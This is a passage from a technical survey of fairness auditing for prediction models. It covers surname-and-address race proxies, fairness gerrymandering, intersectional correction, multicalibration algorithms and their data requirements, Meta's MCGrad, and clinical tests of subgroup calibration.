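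### Guessing the missing attribute

An auditor without demographic records may infer them from other data. American regulators have done this in cases about car loans, which, unlike mortgages, generally come with no record of the borrower's race. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

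Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a district is home to 0.03% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its white people. The probability that someone with that surname in that district is Black is then 0.5 × 0.03 / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01), or 75%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false whenever relatives live near each other.

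Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show how wrong guesses about race affect an audit's result. Each guessed group mixes people of different races, so its average lies between the true averages. If a service reaches 60% of white users and 40% of Black users, the true gap is 20 points. If 90% of the people labelled white and 80% of those labelled Black are labelled correctly, the audit will find rates of 58% and 44%, a gap of 14 points.

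Errors in guessing race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and car insurance premiums by postcode. They found that wrong guesses depended on a neighbourhood's racial make-up and economic conditions. The method tends to label people Black where many Black people live. If everyone in those neighbourhoods gets worse service, the labelled group will look worse off than Black users in general. They also review studies of mortgage data, some of which found that guessed race overstated disparities, while others found that it could understate them.

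*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites research showing that even an accurate proxy for group membership can give an inaccurate estimate of disparity, because the estimate also depends on whether the people it misclassifies are served unusually well or badly. Without further assumptions, guessed labels generally support a range of possible disparities rather than a single figure. Reporting the range gives an auditor weaker evidence but is less likely to mislead.

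### Fairness gerrymandering

Perfect records would not answer the objection from Kearns and colleagues that a system can pass on each attribute separately but fail on combinations of attributes, as in the earlier example of old and young, rural and urban users. An operator who knows which groups are audited can deliberately confine bad service to combinations that nobody checks. This gerrymandering can also happen by accident when a model is trained to satisfy only the listed constraints.

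They propose to require fairness across a very large class of groups at once. For every group in the class,

group's share of the population × gap between its selection rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

where γ is a small limit that the auditor sets. The same formula works for error rates. Checking so many groups takes surprisingly little data. Going from 10 to 20 yes-or-no attributes multiplies the number of groups by about a thousand but only doubles the number of records needed. However, this holds for the product of share and gap, and an auditor can know that product precisely while knowing little about the rate inside a tiny group.

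The formula also allows severe neglect of small groups. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of users could have a selection rate 50 percentage points below average and still pass. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) repeat this criticism from earlier work and prefer to test whether chance could explain each gap.

Finding a badly treated group can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is as hard as predicting the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a rule based on age, sex and district predicts who gets a call noticeably better than a blind guess, the rule describes a group that gets calls at an unusual rate. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find such a rule, even for simple combinations of attributes, but ordinary learning methods often find good ones in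 practice.

The researchers tried this on 1,994 American communities, using a model to predict which had high rates of violent crime. One algorithm trained the model, while another used 18 attributes, mostly about race, to search for the group with the worst weighted gap in false-positive rates. The first algorithm then adjusted the model, and the search resumed. The resulting models ranged from 12% error with a weighted gap of 0.025 to 21% error with almost no gap. Always predicting low crime would have given 30% error. The method can therefore reduce the gap, but in this case doing so made the model considerably less accurate. The records also described communities rather than individuals, and the researchers measured the results on the training data.

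### Auditing the combinations too

Defenders of auditing named groups can accept the objection and add more groups to the list. "Black women" is as much a named group as "women", and it has its own history. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued decades ago that looking at one kind of discrimination at a time misses the harm to people who face several.

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested how much the longer list adds. They used records of 160,016 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2011 to 2019, and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019. Their models predicted early in a visit whether the patient would need a hospital bed, so staff could start looking for one.

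The team compared uncorrected models with two kinds of correction. Marginal correction protected each racial or ethnic group and each gender separately, while intersectional correction protected their combinations. One method, multicalibration, adjusted the finished model's predictions. Another trained the model to lower the highest false-negative rate among the groups while keeping overall accuracy high. A false negative here is a patient the model predicted would go home but who was admitted. The team repeated the comparison 100 times, training on a random half of the visits and testing on the other half.

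| Average across intersectional groups | No correction | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False-negative rate, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |

At Beth Israel Deaconess, correcting for combinations of attributes instead of single attributes doubled the reduction in calibration error. At the children's hospital, most of the improvement came from correcting for single attributes, though correcting for combinations also lowered the false-negative rate from 0.108 to 0.102. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before. The only visible drawback was at the children's hospital, where a measure of precision fell from 0.67 to 0.64 when the team corrected false negatives.

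These gains are modest but worth having. In the average group at Beth Israel Deaconess, a model that protects combinations would miss about 125 of every 1,000 admitted patients instead of 132. The study used past records, so it did not test whether anyone would get a bed sooner.

The evidence is weakest for the smallest groups. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 427 of the visits at Beth Israel Deaconess and 28 at the children's hospital, only 11 of which led to admission. Among the non-Hispanic boys in this group, the false-negative rate fell from 0.134 to 0.103, but the intervals around both figures run from zero to about 0.3. A test set of half the visits would contain five or six admissions from boys and girls together, so one more missed patient could move the rate by 20 percentage points. Lett and colleagues report the fall as significant (p = 0.02), but they compared 100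 random splits of the same few visits, which gives little evidence of how new patients would fare.

### Where the list runs out

The study covered only race, ethnicity and gender, and only combinations that made up at least 0.1% of patients. Adding more characteristics quickly makes the number of combinations unmanageable. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives plausible survey categories, with 6 for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which make 2,520 combinations. A service with 100,000 users would have about 40 people in each combination if they were spread evenly, but in practice many combinations would have far fewer. An auditor has to stop somewhere, and it is hard to justify morally checking one combination but not a finer one.

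Ferrara and colleagues calculate how small a group can be before an audit is pointless. If a system turns down half of all people, it must turn down at least nine members of a group of ten before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If it turns down 90% of people, the group needs at least 35 members, all turned down. By the same reasoning, a service that selects one person in twenty could select nobody from a group of 70 in a single round without the result being statistically significant. Services that select few people are therefore the hardest to audit for neglect of small groups.

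More data would not help detect the neglect of a group that nobody thinks to list. Suppose that one in ten users works night shifts, and that this proportion is the same in every combination of sex, age band and ethnic group. A phone service calls during the day and reaches 20% of the night workers and 60% of everyone else. It then reaches 56% of every demographic group and of every combination of those groups. Auditing every ground in discrimination law could still fail to reveal the gap. People who share a phone could go unnoticed in the same way.

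The Spanish pension case offers a partial way round this, because it reached part-time workers, who are not on the legal list, through their overlap with women. That approach would not help night workers who are spread evenly across the protected groups. Alderman and colleagues do not confine auditors to legal categories, though they acknowledge that no single source of knowledge is comprehensive and that their procedure is not meant to be exhaustive. Interviews with users might well bring up night work or shared phones, but the service would still have to start recording night work before an auditor could compare the rates.

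## Multicalibration: accuracy for every group in a large class

An operator who cannot list every group in advance can instead choose a type of rule and require accurate predictions for every group that such a rule can describe. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed this requirement in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), and it became widely known through the conference version, *Multicalibration* (2018). The rules might be all combinations of four recorded attributes, or all small decision trees, which sort people by a short series of yes-or-no questions. If a phone line logs when each woman answers, one group could be women who share a phone and answer only after eight in the evening. The requirement can cover this group even if nobody thought of it beforehand and discrimination law mentions neither attribute.

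The motivating case is a lender that profits more from studying other borrowers, so its model learns little about a poor community and gives everyone there the same low chance of repaying. That score may be right for the community on average, so a calibration check on the community would find nothing wrong, even though the lender turns down its creditworthy members. If some rule in the class picks out those members, multicalibration requires accurate scores for them too.

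Multicalibration does not cover every conceivable group. Suppose that, once the outcomes are known, an auditor finds a set of borrowers who repaid more often than predicted. The model may have failed to account for something about them, or they may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as a flaw in the model only if a rule in the class could have identified the set from the available data.

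### The definition

Let *x* be a person's score and *p* their true chance of the outcome, given everything on record. Take a group *S*, a score *v* and a small tolerance α. A predictor is α-calibrated on *S* if, for every *v*,

| average of (*x* − *p*) among members of *S* who score *v* | ≤ α

where the definition lets the auditor leave out up to a share α of the group, because some scores have too few people to check. The predictor is α-multicalibrated on a class of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the class. Nobody can observe *p*, so in practice an auditor compares scores with outcomes among enough people for chance to average out.

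Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement, that the average score in each group be within α of the group's average chance. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of needing a call, but the model scores half of them 1 and the other half 0. The average is right, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy for this group, but a service that calls the highest scorers would ignore half of the group for no reason. Multicalibration rules this out, because only half of those who score 1 need a call. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a compromise that requires the right average in every group and calibration only for the population as a whole. This is enough for many of the technical uses of multicalibration and requires less data.

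### The algorithm and one worked correction

The original algorithm repeats a simple correction:

1. Start with an existing model's scores, or give everyone 0.5, and divide the scores into narrow bands.
2. For each group and band, compare the members' average score with the share of them who had the outcome. Skip combinations with too few people.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that combination, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
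4. Go through the groups again until a full pass finds nothing to correct, then give everyone in a band that band's average score.

Suppose a health line's model gives 1,500 women a 0.3 chance of dropping out, and 450 of them do, so the score is right on average. But 500 of these women use shared phones, and half of those 500 drop out. Their dropout rate is 0.2 above their score, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.5.

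The other 1,000 women still score 0.3, but only 200 of them dropped out. This error was hidden before because it and the first error cancelled out. On its next pass, the algorithm finds this error too and lowers their scores to 0.2.

The finished model is the starting model plus the list of corrections. To score a new user, the software computes her starting score and goes through the corrections in order. If she belongs to a correction's group and her current score lies in its band, the software shifts the score. Scoring time is therefore proportional to the number of corrections, however many groups the class contains.

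### Why the corrections come to an end

The algorithm always finishes, even if a correction undoes part of an earlier one. The proof is based on how each correction changes the squared error, which is the square of the difference between a person's outcome (1 or 0) and their score. For the 500 women who share a phone, the total squared error was 250 × 0.7² + 250 × 0.3² = 145 before the correction and 500 × 0.5² = 125 after it. The fall of 20 equals the number of people times the square of the shift, 500 × 0.2².

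This holds in general. If *n* people have outcomes *y* that exceed their scores by δ on average, their differences add up to *n*δ, and shifting every score by δ lowers the total squared error by

Σ(*y* − *x*)² − Σ(*y* − *x* − δ)² = 2δ · *n*δ − *n*δ² = *n*δ²

The algorithm makes a correction only if δ is larger than α in absolute value and the combination contains at least a share β of all users. Each correction therefore lowers the average squared error by more than α²β. If every score starts at 0.5, the average squared error starts at 0.25, and since it can't fall below zero, the algorithm can make at most 0.25/(α²β) corrections. For a tolerance of 0.05 and a minimum share of 1%, the limit is 10,000. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 only brings them closer to the outcomes, so the limit still holds. The published proof uses true probabilities in place of outcomes and allows for sampling error,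 which makes the guaranteed reduction in error smaller by a constant factor.

The same arithmetic explains why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Every correction brings the scores closer to the outcomes, whereas Kearns and colleagues' crime model became much less accurate as they equalised its false-positive rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any collection of starting models, a multicalibrated predictor can have an average squared error at most 6α above that of the best one. This bound is informative only when the tolerance α is small. At α = 0.05 it allows an extra error of 0.3, which is more than the entire error (0.25) of a model that gives everyone 0.5.

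The algorithm can also overfit the sample, because each correction depends on scores that earlier corrections produced. The team limited this risk with a technique from privacy research. The algorithm submits its current average for a group and band, and receives either confirmation that the average is close enough or the right value with a little noise added. Because it never receives exact figures, it has less opportunity to overfit.

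### Why finding the wrongly scored group is hard

The proof limits the number of corrections, but not the work of finding each one. Fifty yes-or-no attributes produce about 3.7 million groups defined by exactly four of them. With ten score bands, one pass takes 37 million comparisons. Using five attributes instead of four would raise the number of groups to 68 million.

A program can avoid going through the list by learning to predict the model's errors. It takes everyone in the 0.3 band and labels each person with their outcome minus their score, so a woman who dropped out gets 0.7 and one who did not gets −0.3. If the scores are too low for women who share a phone, sharing a phone will be correlated with these labels. Any learner that predicts the labels slightly better than chance supplies a useful correction, even if the pattern it finds is not one of the rules in the class. Computer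 scientists call this task weak agnostic learning, "weak" because a slight advantage is enough and "agnostic" because the learner cannot assume that any rule fits the labels well.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any fast method for multicalibration can also be used as a fast weak agnostic learner. Suppose the method is given a set of noisy labels to predict. If a rule in the class is correlated with the labels, the average label in that rule's group differs from the overall average, and a multicalibrated predictor has to get the group's average right. Its scores must then also be correlated with the labels, which is what weak agnostic learning requires.

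Kearns and colleagues' search for badly treated groups faces the same obstacle. Under cryptographic assumptions (roughly, that some easily computed functions look random to any efficient observer), for some classes every multicalibration algorithm needs time that grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups. This is a worst-case result, so practitioners still use heuristic learners such as regression or decision trees, but a badly scored group may still exist when such a learner finds no pattern.

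### MCGrad: boosted trees in place of a list

The best-known heuristic version is MCGrad, which Meta runs on hundreds of its models. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGRAD* that companies had made little use of multicalibration because someone had to define every group by hand, running time grew with the number of groups, and the corrections could make predictions worse. MCGrad's users supply only the attributes that matter to them, such as age and country.

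It relies on gradient boosting, a standard technique that trains many small decision trees in sequence, each on the errors left by the ones before. MCGrad uses these trees to correct an existing model in repeated rounds:

1. Set part of the data aside for validation.
2. Train boosted trees to correct the model's scores, using people's attributes *and the current score* as inputs.
3. Multiply the corrected predictions by a constant close to 1, because boosting deliberately takes steps that are slightly too small.
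4. Feed the new scores into the next round.
5. Stop when another round would make predictions on the validation data worse, then retrain on all the data for the chosen number of rounds.

The current score is the crucial input because it lets a tree split people by score, just as it splits them by age. One of the tree's end points, or leaves, might contain users over 60 who share a phone and have scores between 0.25 and 0.35. The original algorithm checks such combinations of group and score band one at a time. Boosting brings the average error in these leaves close to zero.

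One round is not enough, because the corrections move people into other score bands, where their new scores may be wrong in new ways. If the scores eventually settle, the final predictor is multicalibrated for the groups that the trees can describe. Early stopping can end the process before then, but it protects the original model, because MCGrad leaves the scores unchanged if the first round fails to improve the validation results.

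The default settings also limit which groups the trees can isolate. To keep the trees from fitting noise, the settings require each leaf to contain at least 160 people and the sum of score × (1 − score) over those people to be at least 20. When scores are near 0.5, 160 people are enough to meet both conditions. When scores are near 0.01, as they might be for a rare outcome, the second condition requires about 2,000 people. No leaf could then isolate a neglected group of 1,500, though several overlapping leaves might correct part of the group's error.

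### Measuring the error

Theorists usually measure multicalibration error with a formula that takes the worst group in the class:

error = max over groups *S* of Σ over scores *v* of (share of all users who are in *S* and score *v*) × |*v* − their outcome rate|

If the health line has 10,000 users, the 500 women who share a phone and are wrongly scored 0.3 contribute 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the error. An error of 0.01 can therefore mean that 5% of users have scores that are off by 0.2.

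Real models produce thousands of distinct scores, so analysts usually sort them into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel, while narrow ones contain so few people that most of the apparent error is noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins with a method based on the Kuiper statistic. They order a group's members from lowest score to highest and keep a running total of outcome minus score. The measure is the difference between the total's highest and lowest points, divided by the number of members. It equals the largest net error over any range of scores.

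For example, a group of 100 might have 50 people who score 0.3 and 50 who score 0.7, with half of each set having the outcome. The model predicted 15 outcomes among the low scorers and 25 occurred, so the running total rises to about 10. It predicted 35 among the high scorers and 25 occurred, so the total falls back to about zero. The average error is zero, but the measure is about 0.10.

Guy and colleagues then divide this error by the amount of noise to expect in a group of that size, which is 0.046 here. The ratio is 2.2. Even perfect calibration would produce a ratio of up to about 1.6 on average, so 2.2 is weak evidence of a problem. With the same error in a group of 1,000, the ratio would be 6.9. A group of 100 needs an error about ten times as large as a group of 10,000 to get the same ratio. The overall measure is the highest ratio in any group, rescaled to the size of the full population's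 error. The group with the highest ratio has the strongest evidence of miscalibration, but its members may not be the worst off.

The highest ratio also depends on which groups the analyst checks. Guy and colleagues generate groups at random. They pick an attribute, split people at its median value, keep one half, check that group, and repeat until about ten people remain. This covers many unexpected combinations of attributes, but it is still a sample of the class.

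Tax and colleagues compared methods on 11 public datasets by the highest ratio, without the rescaling. For groups generated from all the available attributes, MCGrad reduced this ratio by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for another tree-based method and 1.4% for the original algorithm. The other two methods corrected only a short list of specified groups. MCGrad was not given this list but still achieved a larger reduction on it, 54% compared with 51% and 36%. When limited to one round, MCGrad left more than twice as much error on six of the datasets.

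All these measures require data on who had the outcome. A service may have confirmed only some of the people who need help and have no outcome data for anyone else. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate the error in this case. Suppose 20% of all users need help, and 10% of the confirmed cases are rural women with scores near 0.3. Then rural women in need with such scores make up about 2% of all users. If the scores imply only 1%, they are too low. The method requires the overall rate of need, and the confirmed cases must be a random sample of everyone in need. If one group's needs are confirmed less often than other people's, the sample is not random, and scores that are too low for that group could look accurate or even too high.

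### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a learner needs about ε⁻³ records to bring the error, measured by the theorists' formula, down to a target ε if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Plain calibration and calibration in a fixed set of groups each need only about ε⁻². The figures below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they only indicate orders of magnitude.

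| Requirement | Records needed | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration, or a fixed set of groups | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibration overall, and the right average in every group | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration, number of groups may grow | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
| Multicalibration of a mean and a variance together | ε⁻⁴ | 100,000,000 |

Plain calibration needs little data because a model can satisfy it by giving everyone the overall outcome rate as a score. About 10,000 records are enough to estimate that one rate to within 0.01. The proof for multicalibration constructs a population with about 1/ε types of people, whose outcome rates rise in small steps, and a set of groups that forces the predictor to tell the types apart. At ε = 0.01, the predictor has to learn about 100 rates, each of which takes about 10,000 records.

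The lower rate for a fixed set of groups comes from a simple method that needs many more records as groups are added. The method estimates the outcome rate in each cell, and *k* groups divide people into up to 2^*k* cells. Three groups make up to 8 cells and require about 80,000 records. Ten groups make up to 1,024 and would require 10 million, more than the general method needs.

The general method, like Kearns and colleagues' audit, needs few extra records to cover extra groups. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, put the requirement at about (1/ε + log of the number of groups)/ε². For the 3.7 million groups in the earlier example, this is about 1.15 million records, 15% more than the million required by the 1/ε term alone. Halving the error ε takes about eight times the data.

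Earlier methods reached the ε⁻³ rate only by randomising their scores, a requirement that Noarov and Roth also removed. Suppose half of a service's users always respond and half never do. A model gives those who never respond a score of 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for those who always respond. The model is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the people who score 1/3 respond, as do two thirds of those who score 2/3. But two identical people can get different scores, and the same person's score can change from one day to the next. If the operator fixed each type's score at 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration would be lost. Noarov and Roth's method first uses the data to narrow the range of scores allowed for types of people it has seen often, and only then fixes the scores. The original algorithm also gave fixed scores, but its guarantee requires about ε⁻⁷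 records, or a hundred trillion at ε = 0.01.

The second row of the table is Lu, Noarov and Roth's compromise, which applies to randomised scores. Fixed scores need somewhat more data. The last row comes from *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), which gives the example of a hospital that predicts both how long patients will stay and how much their stays will vary.

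A program that never lists the groups may need even more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers programs that can access the groups only through a learner that returns the rule that best fits some weighted data. These programs need about *d*/ε³ records, where *d* measures how rich the class of rules is. With *d* = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 million records, while a program that can go through the whole class needs about 2 million. Some rich classes do require the larger amount, but the classes a service would use may not.

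These are all worst-case figures, and real populations may be easier to learn, but they suggest roughly what error a service can expect. SAHELI served about 350,000 mothers over several years. Ignoring constants and assuming every outcome was recorded, that would be enough data for an error of about 0.014.

### Checking a model that someone else trained

A regulator may only want to estimate the error of an existing model, which can take less data than training a new one. Okoroafor shows that if the model uses *m* distinct scores, about (*d* + *m*)/ε² records are enough and at least about √*d*/ε² are necessary. With 20 scores, *d* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the number of records needed is between about 100,000 and 1.2 million.

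For some classes, working out how far an existing model falls short of multicalibration is harder than training a multicalibrated one. Within a group, the scores may be too high at some levels and too low at others, and the formula counts both kinds of error in full. The regulator therefore has to find the worst combination of a group and a pattern of "too high" and "too low" across the scores. With twenty scores there are about a million patterns, and each requires its own search through the class. Okoroafor proves that no efficient algorithm can get within a certain constant factor of the true error for every class, even when a single search is fast. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient randomised algorithm.

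Regulators can get a rougher estimate, within a factor of √*m* (about 4.5 for 20 scores), with fewer than 4*m* searches. They can also look for the worst group at each score separately and add up the results, which takes 2*m* searches. This total, the swap error, is never lower than the ordinary error, so if it is low, the ordinary error is low too. But a high swap error does not prove that any single group has a large error, and estimating the swap error may take up to *m* × *d*/ε² records, or 20 million in the same example.

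### What the guarantee leaves out

A multicalibrated model can still be badly wrong about a group that no rule in the class describes. If the phone line records neither working hours nor anything related to them, this method cannot detect night workers, and neither can an auditor with a list. It also misses a group that takes six attributes to describe if the class allows only four. A richer class requires little extra data if the program can go through all of it, but it requires much more computation. O'Neill and Costello (2026) write in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that implementations seldom consider more than two or three protected attributes.

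Multicalibration can also miss errors in small groups. The original definition applies the same tolerance within each group above a minimum share of the population, and it leaves out smaller groups. The theorists' formula has no minimum, but it weights errors by the group's share, so it allows large errors in small groups, as Kearns and colleagues' criterion does. Guaranteeing that scores for a group with 2% of users are within 10 points would require ε = 0.002, which makes ε⁻³ equal to 125 million.

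This limit affects some people far more than others. O'Neill and Costello sorted the people in a standard set of American census records into cells whose members were identical on every recorded variable. Cells of 25 or fewer people contained 37% of non-white people but only 9% of white people. As an alternative, they propose a classifier that accounts for how little a small sample shows. If none of three people in a cell has the outcome, the estimated rate is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. If none of 100 has it, the estimate is about 1%. Predictions for small cells must also fit the evidence for the larger groups they belong to. The classifier declines to answer when the data are inconsistent with both a yes and a no, as when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the outcome. This avoids false confidence, but an office with places to fill must still decide about the people the classifier gives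 no answer for.

Multicalibration also checks predictions only against the recorded outcome, so a model can predict costs or clicks accurately in every group and still be wrong about what people need. A model that is accurate on past records may also become inaccurate when the service or its users change, so online versions of multicalibration keep correcting the predictions.

Even accurate predictions of the right outcome can lead to neglect, because an allocation rule turns them into decisions. Suppose 40 of 100 people need help in each of two groups, and the service helps everyone who scores above 0.5. In the first group, half of the members score 0.7 and half score 0.1, and both scores are accurate. The service reaches 35 of the 40 people in need. Its data on the second group are poorer, so everyone there scores 0.4, which is also accurate, and the service reaches none of them. If the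 records don't distinguish members of the second group from one another, no correction to the scores can help, and the false-negative rates stay at 12.5% and 100%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider such differences acceptable in some cases. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. On the dry days, the first city had a much higher forecast chance of rain than the second, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so they see no unfairness in the forecasts. They accept that past discrimination can justify preferential treatment, and leave open how to combine it with multicalibration. Their argument is a better defence of the forecast than of the service that uses it, because an operator who sees that everyone in a group scores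 0.4 can collect better data about them, lower the threshold or reserve places.

Accurate engagement scores are also not enough for a service like SAHELI, because the Whittle index depends on the difference between two predictions, one with a call and one without. If each prediction for a group is off by up to five points, the difference can be off by as much as ten. If a call would raise one woman's chance of engaging by 20 points and another's by 5, errors of that size could reverse the order in which they get calls.

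## What multicalibration has achieved in health care and at Meta

The largest practical tests of multicalibration were at an Israeli health organisation and Meta. It improved predictions in both, though a large benchmark study found that many well-trained models gain little or nothing from it. None of this work measured whether people neglected by a service then received more of that service.

### Heart and fracture risk in Israel

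*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) describes the first large clinical test of multicalibration. The team applied two established medical scores, one for cardiovascular disease and one for fractures caused by osteoporosis, each to the past records of more than a million patients. They formed groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and corrected the scores with an adapted version of the original multicalibration algorithm. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), each group had at least 5,000 members, and the team tested the corrections on the 30% of patients whose records the algorithm had not used.

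Both scores were well calibrated for the population as a whole but poorly calibrated for many groups. The main measure was the odds of the event actually observed in a group divided by the odds that the score predicted. A ratio of 1 means that the score is right on average, and a higher ratio means that it is too low. The team's preliminary results give the range:

| | Lowest fifth of groups | Highest fifth of groups |
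|---|---|---|
| Heart score, before correction | below 0.81 | above 1.49 |
| Heart score, after | below 0.97 | above 1.07 |
| Fracture score, before correction | below 0.87 | above 1.25 |
| Fracture score, after | below 0.95 | above 1.03 |

If the score gives a group an average risk of 10%, a ratio of 1.49 means about 14% of its members had the event, and a ratio of 0.81 means about 8% did. In the final results, the correction cut the variance of the ratio between groups by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical spread between groups fell by about 89% and 76%, respectively. The corrected scores ranked patients by risk as well as the original ones did.

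These are large improvements, but the ratio measures only whether predictions are right on average for each group, which is the weaker requirement, multiaccuracy. Tseng and colleagues also report a calibration slope of 0.876, apparently for the corrected heart score. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one usually means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, so errors may remain at particular levels of risk. The minimum group size also excludes any group with less than about 0.5% of the patients.

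Whether such a correction changes anyone's care depends on how a clinic uses the score. Suppose a clinic offers treatment to everyone with a risk of at least 10%. A group that scores 8% with a ratio of 1.49 has a true risk of about 11.5%, so the clinic would offer its members treatment only after the correction. If the clinic has a fixed number of places and gives them to the highest scorers, the correction helps the group only if its members move above other patients in the ranking. The study used past records, so it didn't change anyone's treatment.

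### New places and new patients

A correction learned from one population may not suit another. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) trained models on real patient data and corrected them by enforcing multiaccuracy, rather than full multicalibration, across groups that combined attributes such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. They then tested the models on patients unlike those in the training data, simulating a change of place and time in one experiment and a change caused by migration in the other.

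Averaged over the two experiments, the correction reduced the groups' mean calibration error by 71.8% and the variance between groups by 70.7%, both measured in the new populations. That variance reduction implies that the spread between groups fell by a little under half, compared with 76% to 89% in the earlier study. A good part of the benefit can therefore remain after a shift in population, but comparing the two studies does not show how much was lost, because they used different models and patients.

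Theory gives some idea of when to expect this, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extended it to weaker assumptions. If the new population is a different mix of groups whose scores were already right, the scores stay right. But if a new treatment halves the risk for older migrants, a correction that had raised their scores makes the predictions worse. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad, Meta's method, can do harm after some such changes.

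### Meta's production models

Meta tested MCGrad on two of its internal platforms for training models. The first, Looper, runs live experiments that compare a new version of a model with the current one, and promotes the new version if it does significantly better on a chosen measure. All 27 models in the test already used Platt scaling, a common correction that applies the same S-shaped curve to every user's scores. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them and replaced the existing versions.

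Tax and colleagues could recover exact figures for four of these models. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds the relevant cases without raising false alarms. This area rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for one model, from 0.18 to 0.24 for another, and from 0.627 to 0.635 for the model that gained least.

On the second platform, the team evaluated 120 models on test data with and without MCGrad. MCGrad reduced log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most, for 88.7% of the models and calibration error for 86%. The median reduction in log loss was 1.4%. In a later round with 65 models, log loss fell for 80.3% of them, and the median reduction was 0.9%. For the worst-affected tenth of that round, log loss rose by at least 1.75% and calibration error by at least 26%. The team examined a sample of the bad results and traced most of them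 to engineers' mistakes, such as training a model on one population and testing it on another. An adaptive service can develop the same mismatch without any such mistake, because its users change.

All these figures are averages over a model's users, so none shows how a badly served group fared. An overall improvement of 1.4% could hide a 10% rise in log loss for 2% of users, or a large gain for a small neglected group. The paper describes the models only as yes-or-no classifiers that serve live traffic, so we also can't tell how better predictions would affect the people concerned.

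MCGrad's safeguards work on averages too. Early stopping depends on the average loss, so it can rule out a round that would have helped a small group. The team chose the default settings from those that never worsened overall performance on 35 internal datasets, because Meta's engineers would not accept a method that made it worse. This made adoption easier, and an operator loses little by trying such a method. But Meta's results therefore cannot show what happens when helping one group means doing somewhat worse for everyone else.

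### When ordinary training is enough

Before MCGrad appeared, Hansen, Devic and colleagues questioned in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) whether operators needed a special correction at all. They ran two families of multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60. They compared ordinary training alone with ordinary training followed by either a standard correction or multicalibration. They held any records used for either correction out of training, as an operator with limited data would have to. They judged each method mainly by the calibration error in its worst group.

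On the five tabular datasets, models that were well calibrated overall usually also had low errors in their worst group. The table gives results for MEPS, an American survey of medical spending and visits that has about 10,000 records. Isotonic regression, the standard correction shown here, replaces scores with observed outcome rates while keeping people in the same order. Like Platt scaling, it applies the same curve to everyone.

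| Starting model | Worst-group error, no correction | After isotonic regression | After the original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

Multicalibration did not improve the neural network or logistic regression. The other two models, which are known for poor calibration, improved a lot, but the last column needs some caution because the algorithm ended with the same error and accuracy (83.5%) whatever model it started from. About 83% of the people in this dataset do not have the outcome, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be about as accurate. The most likely explanation is that the setting with the lowest worst-group error used nearly all the data for the correction and left the starting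 model almost untrained. Such a score may be fairly well calibrated in every group but of little use for deciding who should get a limited service.

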